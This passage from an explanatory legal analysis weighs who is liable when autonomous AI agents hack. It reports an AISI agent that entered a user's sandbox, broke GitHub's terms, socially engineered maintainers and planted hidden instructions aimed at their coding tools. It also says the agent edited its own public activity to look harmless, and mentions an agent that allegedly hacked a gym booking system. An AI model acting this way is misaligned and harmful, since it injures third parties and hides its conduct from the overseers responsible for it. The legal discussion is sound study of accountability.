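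The agent came closest to a completed intrusion when it briefly gained access to the sandbox of a member of the public who had chosen to run its code. AISI could argue that this choice was consent, and the person could reply that they had agreed to run a program for inspection, not to give its author access to the sandbox.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thinks breach of contract may be the most immediate basis for liability in such cases, because AISI reports that GitHub confirmed the agent had violated its terms. But no AISI employee opened the accounts. UNCITRAL's model law would attribute an agreement to the person who uses a system to make agreements, and AISI could argue that it was using the agent to solve a hacking challenge. GitHub could answer that an operator who gives an agent access to the open internet must expect it to accept a website's terms. GitHub has the better argument,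 because a rule that freed operators from every agreement they had not foreseen would reward them for paying less attention.

The maintainers would most naturally sue for negligence, and the Crown can be sued for its employees' carelessness. But the claim would fail for lack of damage, because the maintainers lost little besides time. Whether the harm was foreseeable would be a closer question. AISI says it had never seen social engineering of real people before, but Hugging Face had announced its break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI had admitted responsibility on 21 July, four days before AISI's agents first went out of bounds. A claimant would also quote AISI's admission that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

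If a maintainer's coding tool had obeyed the hidden text and the malware had erased the maintainer's files, AISI would face a serious negligence claim. Anthropic, as the model's developer, could argue that AISI had chosen the instructions, the internet access and the disabled filters. The coding tool's vendor might be liable under the new EU directive if the maintainer lived in the EU, used a version placed on the market after its rules took effect, and worked on the project as a hobby. A professional developer with the same loss would have no claim under the directive.

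Proof would be difficult because the agent had edited its own public activity to look harmless. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to keep records that their agents cannot alter, and to check whether those records alone show an agent's instructions, credentials and outside contacts. Cohen and colleagues recommend documenting each decision to reduce safeguards as a defence against allegations of recklessness, though such a document can also prove that the company knew of the danger.

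### Proposals for changing the law

Strict liability would make operators pay for the harm their agents cause, however careful they had been. Claimants would not have to prove intent, and operators would have a reason to limit what their agents can reach. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti compares the developers to a tiger owner who left the cage unlocked. The comparison supports a tougher rule than Nelson's, since English and US law generally hold a tiger's keeper liable even if the cage had a good lock.

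Calo thinks US courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Legislators could still impose it, but they would have to decide who counts as the operator. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. Strict liability for operators might make the gym-goer pay for a method he neither chose nor understood. Lior would put primary responsibility on the leading AI developers, with a share for companies whose hosting or deployment choices contribute to the harm. This approach fits the gym case better, though it is harder to apply to an open model that anyone can modify.

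Another approach is to give assistant vendors specific duties, such as asking users to confirm payments or promptly warning the public about flaws. A vendor can protect millions of users at once, and courts find it easier to judge whether a vendor broke a specific rule than whether its security was "reasonable". But fixed rules quickly become outdated in this field, and mandatory confirmation may produce more prompts that nobody reads. Vendor duties also don't address the operator who sent the attack. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that US lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether to use the CFAA, Federal Trade Commission rules or new federal laws against AI companies. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face break-in. Their request may lead to enforcement, but the break-in was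 a direct hack and did not involve a manipulated assistant.

Contracts can divide losses without new legislation, and the UKJT expects them to be the main way of doing so within an AI supply chain. They help a company that can negotiate with its vendor, but they do little for a consumer who accepts standard terms and nothing for the GitHub maintainers, who had no contract with AISI or Anthropic.

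Insurance could pay victims when the person responsible can't, and insurers could charge careless operators more. But insurers need a record of losses to set prices, and most published attacks on assistants are demonstrations in which nobody lost anything. Many existing policies also set a lower limit for money that a fraudster tricks an employee into sending than for money that a hacker transfers out of the company's account. An assistant tricked into paying a fraudster fits neither case well, which may leave a gap in coverage. A business that lets an assistant handle payments should ask its insurer which limit applies.
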